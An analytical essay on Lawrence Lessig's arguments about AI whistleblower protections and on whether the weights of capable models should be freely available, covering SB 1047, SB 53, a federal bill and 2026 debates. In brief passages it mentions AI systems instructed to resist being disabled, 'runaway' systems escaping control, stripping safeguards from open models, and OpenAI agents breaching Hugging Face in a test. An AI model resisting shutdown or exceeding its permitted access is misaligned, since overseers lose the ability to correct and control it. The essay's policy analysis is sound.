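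Technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific charge in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton also faulted such letters for including little about what safe development would look like. He acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the missing details, and concluded that employees should be able to talk about the risks they saw.

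When Newton pressed him on a podcast, Kokotajlo answered that the dangers of advanced AI were evident from public information. That answer weakens the case for the fourth principle, because people who can make their argument from public sources don't need to reveal secrets. The principle matters more for showing that a particular company has behaved badly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Newton found this kind of detail missing in 2024, and outsiders could not have worked it out from public sources.

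### Lessig's replies

In a June 2024 op-ed for CNN, Lessig urged OpenAI and other companies to adopt the four principles. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Lessig argued that employees have a right to report illegal conduct but not conduct that is merely unsafe. This was Lessig's best point, and Achiam did not dispute it.

Lessig also compared the right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. The comparison suits an anonymous reporting channel, where a false alarm wastes some time but does little other damage. It suits the fourth principle less well, because a company cannot take back a secret once someone has published it.

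He gave a further reason in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024). He called it naive to think that AI companies could police themselves, and said that if there was a risk, "they're not going to take care of it". That is a good reason to let employees go outside the company, but it does not explain why they should be free to take confidential material to the press when they could go to a regulator. Lessig himself concluded, "We need regulation". OpenAI told the same reporter that its policy protected reports to any government agency, but it still prohibited employees from revealing trade secrets.

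Lessig did not say in either the Gazetteer or the Bloomberg article what confidential information an employee should be able to publish, or who should decide that other channels had failed. Gazetteer asked him whether Kokotajlo was taking a legal risk by speaking on a podcast. As Kokotajlo's lawyer, Lessig declined to say, but he said he was considering both litigation and legislation to win his clients the freedom to speak. He also discussed the potential scope of the right on a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Lessig and Patja's *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (2024).

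### What the law protects

Protecting whistleblowers has had wider support than the rest of Lessig's programme. Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, supported its whistleblower provisions. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Wiener put narrower whistleblower protections into SB 53, which CalMatters (2025) reported would take effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

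All three measures protect some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken, as Lessig wanted. The table compares those protections, using LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* for the California law and Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* for the federal bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
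| Which dangers count | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | A risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Where they may report outside the company | The attorney general or state Labor Commissioner | The attorney general or a federal authority | Federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
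| Disclosure to the press | Not protected | Not explicitly protected | Not protected |

The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would get little help from SB 53. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the law's threshold, and LawAI points out that the law does not count a cyberattack, however large, that a person directs the model to carry out. The law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had violated it, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework, because any employee may report a violation. The federal bill would probably protect her if she took the test results to a regulator. None of the three would clearly protect her if she gave them to a newspaper.

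Legislators' position on confidential information is therefore closer to Achiam's than to the letter's. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, think this is sensible and warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors with impunity. But reporting to officials is a good substitute for going public only if the officials can act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could follow SB 53 exactly and the company could still release the model, which is the situation the fourth principle was meant to address.

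The penalties are also weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 classes a developer as "large". The employee can also sue for damages, which is a stronger deterrent.

Congress had not passed the federal bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. Both versions would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against people who make protected reports, but companies could still ask staff to sign them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office finding that such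 agreements deter people even when unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. The SEC already treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself.

The bill also does not clearly cover the threat that Kokotajlo faced. It bans retaliation in general terms, and Sayidali and colleagues think a court might decide that the ban does not apply to taking back equity in a private company because the equity's value is too speculative. They propose adding one sentence that names the practice as illegal retaliation.

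## Should the weights of the most capable models be freely available?

The fact that nobody can take back a published secret counted against Lessig's case for the right to warn, but it supports his argument about model weights. In an essay for The Economist on 29 July 2024, he argued that people who apply the principles of open-source software to AI may be exaggerating how alike the two are. He accepted that people could learn something from the weights, but set this against the "enormous risk of misuse" of highly capable models. "At some point, that risk is clearly too great," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*.

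### How weights differ from code

A programmer can read the source code of Linux, the free operating system, and correct mistakes in it. An AI model has at least three parts: the code that trains and runs it, the data it learned from, and the weights. The weights are enough to run the model, but nobody can read billions of them the way a programmer reads code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also criticise the open-source analogy, and discuss computing power, data, code and weights separately.

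The benefits and dangers of openness come partly from different parts of a model. The investor David Siegel defended open models in a July 2026 essay published by the Siegel Family Endowment (2026), but wrote that for almost everything he had argued, seeing the code and data behind a model matters more than being able to run it. This supports Lessig's case, because a developer could publish the code and data of a dangerous model but withhold the weights, and few others could afford to train it again. Some research would suffer, because studies of a model's inner workings and safety often need the weights, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

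In his interview with Transformer, Lessig compared open weights to a bomb that a company gives away with no sure way to defuse it. Suppose a company learns that its model can help someone make a pathogen. It can block those requests the same day if it runs the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights, it can release a safer version, but the people it is worried about will keep the old one and can strip out its safeguards.

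Lessig said he might stop worrying if chips had built-in kill switches, if users could not remove a model's safeguards, and if scientists better understood how to control AI. None of this was true yet. He also worried that someone could deploy a system with instructions to protect itself from being disabled.

Lessig conceded that the models of 2024 posed little risk and that open models were the only way AI would reach the developing world. The second point is compatible with his argument, because restricting only the most capable models would leave weaker ones free for anyone to use. But poorer countries would then depend on a few foreign companies for the best models. He did not say how capable a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private.

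### How much risk do open weights add?

The main objection in 2024 was that the evidence of danger was thin. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers including some from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, proposed judging open models by their "marginal risk". This is the extra risk that open weights create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

Suppose the chance of a biological attack in a given year is 2 per cent when people have a search engine and closed models, and that publishing a certain model's weights would raise it to 2.5 per cent. The marginal risk is half a percentage point. If an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, the release adds an expected $50 million of damage a year, which can be compared with its benefits. These figures are invented, and the comparison is difficult in practice because nobody knows the real ones.

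Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers estimate marginal risk by first identifying the attackers and what they would do. Researchers should then work out how large the risk already is and what defences exist, look for evidence that open models increase the risk, and assess how easily new defences could deal with it. They should also state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found that most did not clearly show a marginal risk. On biological weapons, they cited two studies in which language models gave people little more useful information than the internet did.

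The test does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune open models to depict a specific person and easily get around any safeguards. The researchers also noted that a marginal risk may exist even if a study fails to show it. They left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, which was one of Lessig's worries.

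The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reached a similar view in a report published the day after Lessig's essay. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to conclude that restrictions would "never be appropriate in the future". According to its fact sheet (NTIA (2024)), the government should monitor the risks but not restrict the systems then available. Lofgren cited both the agency and Kapoor and colleagues in her letter against SB 1047. But the agency's finding is compatible with Lessig's essay, because he was arguing about more capable models and had conceded that existing ones were fairly safe.

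They differed more over how to learn about the risk. The NTIA thought prohibiting releases would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence they needed. But evidence that criminals have used a model comes only after the weights are public and nobody can withdraw them. Testing a model before release avoids this problem, though a developer's own tests may miss uses that thousands of outsiders would find.

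Marginal risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison. If five successive models each raise the chance of an attack by half a point, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every release seems to add little risk. Together they raise the chance from 2 to 4.5 per cent. The test is good at exposing exaggerated fears about a single model but can miss a gradual increase.

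### Did Lessig abandon his principles?

Transformer called Lessig a "one-time advocate for openness", which implied he had changed sides. He replied that believing in Linux did not commit him to leaving every risk "open to the world to exploit".

Lessig's reply is convincing for Creative Commons, because its licences let authors decide what to share and have never obliged anyone to publish. It is harder to square with the free-software movement, which holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the equivalent case for AI, arguing that a model can truly be the user's property only if its weights are open, because otherwise a company lets people use it on the company's terms. Lessig's reply does not address this. Someone can think that users have a right to own their tools and still make an exception for very dangerous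 ones, but Lessig would have to say how wide that exception is.

He also rejected the argument that openness would make AI safer because it had made software safer. He called it "obviously fallacious", because nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb.

The analogy is right that spreading a weapon is easier than collecting it again. But a nuclear bomb has almost no peaceful use, while the same model can help a student with homework, a company with its accounts and a criminal with an attack. It can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software, whereas owning a bomb does not repair the damage from someone else's. Siegel wrote that nobody responds to the dangers of science by "classifying physics", but governments do classify the design of nuclear weapons and leave most other physics open. They can do this because a bomb design is separate from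 the rest of physics, but nobody knows how to remove everything dangerous from a model's weights and leave everything useful.

Lessig could have made a better argument. Openness makes Linux safer because someone who finds a flaw can fix it, and users then install the fix. With AI, the danger is often that the model works exactly as a criminal intends, so it has no flaw that the criminal would want to fix.

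By April 2026, Lessig himself was distinguishing AI from nuclear weapons. In Harvard Law Today's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026), he said that people had understood the threat from nuclear weapons and known how to identify who had them, but did not know what the risks of AI were or whether they could control them. He also thought the spread of AI would be harder to prevent because private companies, as well as states, were developing it. These differences strengthen his case for caution but weaken his analogy, since much of the success in limiting nuclear weapons came from knowing what to look for.

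### What would SB 1047 have meant for open-weight models?

Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, objected to the bill in a joint letter with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. They wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before he amended the bill. They argued that open models lower costs for startups and universities, and that researchers and regulators can test them more easily. Outsiders can test a closed model too, but they need the company's permission, and the company may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat their tests.

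The three organisations said that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This was a fair criticism of the phrase "reasonable assurance", which the amendments removed, but less fair to the bill as a whole. A kidnapper can write a ransom note by hand, so the word processor adds no risk. SB 1047 already excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere, and counted only very large harms.

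According to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), Fei-Fei Li warned that limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. No model available in 2024 was large enough for the limits to apply, so her students could have kept using the ones they had. Her warning makes more sense as a prediction that companies would not publish their next models.

Lofgren made that prediction too. She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for "a party misusing their technology downstream", and that developers would stop releasing open models in response. In The Nation, Lessig answered the same claim with "Wrong", because misuse alone created no liability. But he then quoted the bill's duty to take reasonable care to prevent "covered models and covered model derivatives" from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and a derivative is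 typically a copy that someone else has modified.

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights. A criminal then removes the safeguards for $50,000 and uses the model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The attack alone would not make the company liable. But if the company had never tested how easily users could remove the safeguards, the attorney general could argue that it had not taken reasonable care, and seek damages and a penalty of up to $20 million. The criminal's copy may have cost too little to count as a derivative, but the duty of care also covered the original model.

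Lofgren therefore left out the need to prove carelessness, and Lessig gave too little weight to developers' duty to guard against misuse by others. That duty would have been harder for open-weight developers to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can show reasonable care by watching for suspicious customers and cutting them off. A company that publishes the weights can do neither, so for a dangerous enough model the only adequate precaution might be not to publish them.

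Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill would favour closed models in practice, though most of its rules were the same for open and closed models. The firm particularly objected to an advisory committee on open-source models, because a court might treat the committee's guidelines as evidence of what was reasonable. Lessig could reply that the law should require more of developers who give up control of their models, because the risk is greater. The bill is also unlikely to have been meant to help closed developers, since OpenAI and Google both opposed it.

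In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes the wider problem that safety proposals often assume one company develops a product and can govern how people use it. He reports that in recent California debates, open-source developers explained this problem to legislators and secured changes that kept the safety goals.

#### The "kill switch"

The dispute over shutdown arose partly because people were reading different drafts. Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August that developers would have to be able to shut down every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", which was a correct reading of the July draft. Wiener told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was "clear" that the duty ended once a developer had open-sourced a model. The final text, which Lessig read, was clear on this point, but the July draft was not.

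The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, just as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. This would be a serious problem if a developer had to build a remote control into weights that other people had downloaded, but a company that runs its own model can turn off the servers instead.

Lofgren objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". Lessig replied that the bill did not require a kill switch, only that developers be able to shut down their own software, and he compared this to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid. His distinction is a quibble over words, since people used "kill switch" to mean the ability to shut down a model. The comparison is better but not exact, because a circuit breaker trips when it detects a fault, whereas a company decides when to shut down a model and may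 do so for reasons its customers dislike.

Entrepreneurs already run this risk with closed models. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models worldwide because it had no practical way to enforce a US export order based on nationality, The Next Web reported. Customers who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it, even under the final text of SB 1047, so Lofgren's fear applied least to the open models she wanted to protect.

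Lessig also argued that companies would be more willing to build on open-source models with circuit breakers, because they could avoid being sued for the harm a runaway model caused. This conflicts with his point that the duty did not extend to copies that others were running. Those copies would not be required to have a circuit breaker, and the developer could not stop them. The exemption made the bill tolerable for open-weight developers, but it left no way to stop the "bomb" he had described to Transformer. The bill relied on testing the model before release to address that danger.

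#### Was Lessig consistent?

The members of Congress cited the NTIA's advice that government should not restrict open weights "at this time". Lessig agreed in The Nation, a month after arguing in The Economist that some models should not be freely available. The two statements are consistent if, as he had told Transformer, the models of 2024 had not yet reached the point where the risk becomes too great.

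But Lessig went on to say that SB 1047 did nothing to "restrict access" to models and only required developers to have safety protocols. That was wrong, because the bill also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would probably have restricted nothing in 2024, but it could have restricted the more dangerous models that he had said should not be freely available. He would have done better to defend the ban, which was the part of the bill closest to his essay's argument.

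### Open weights in 2026

The argument returned in July 2026, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American technology companies responded with a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed.

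In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories conceded Lessig's premise that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he doubted that wide access would help defenders more than attackers. He feared it would help attackers more in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,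 open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but Amodei's proposal is close to what Lessig supported in 2024, and it would apply to Anthropic too.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. OpenAI's agents carried out one of the most serious breaches of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, during an internal test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the attack did not involve open weights.

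The larger difficulty for Lessig's position is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. Open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 per cent of AI usage in some weeks of 2025, according to a study by Andreessen Horowitz and the model marketplace OpenRouter. If Kimi K3 is already free to download, an American company can say that publishing a similar model adds little risk, and by the marginal test it would be right. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so would serve China's own interest.

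Amodei also responded to reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out. Such a ban would target models by country of origin, whereas Lessig's objection would apply to any sufficiently dangerous model.

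Open weights may also matter less to his other worry, that people will lose control of AI. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the models inside leading companies are far ahead of open ones, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to have their models improve themselves. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument is plausible as long as the gap lasts.

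Lessig has become more worried about existing models since 2024. He told Harvard Law Today in April 2026 that "we're not ready to deal with the threat from this generation of technology". He distinguished "bad man" threats, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, from the "runaway threat" of systems that people cannot control. He had warned about the first danger in The Economist, but this time he did not mention open weights or say whether any model had yet reached the point at which its weights should no longer be free.
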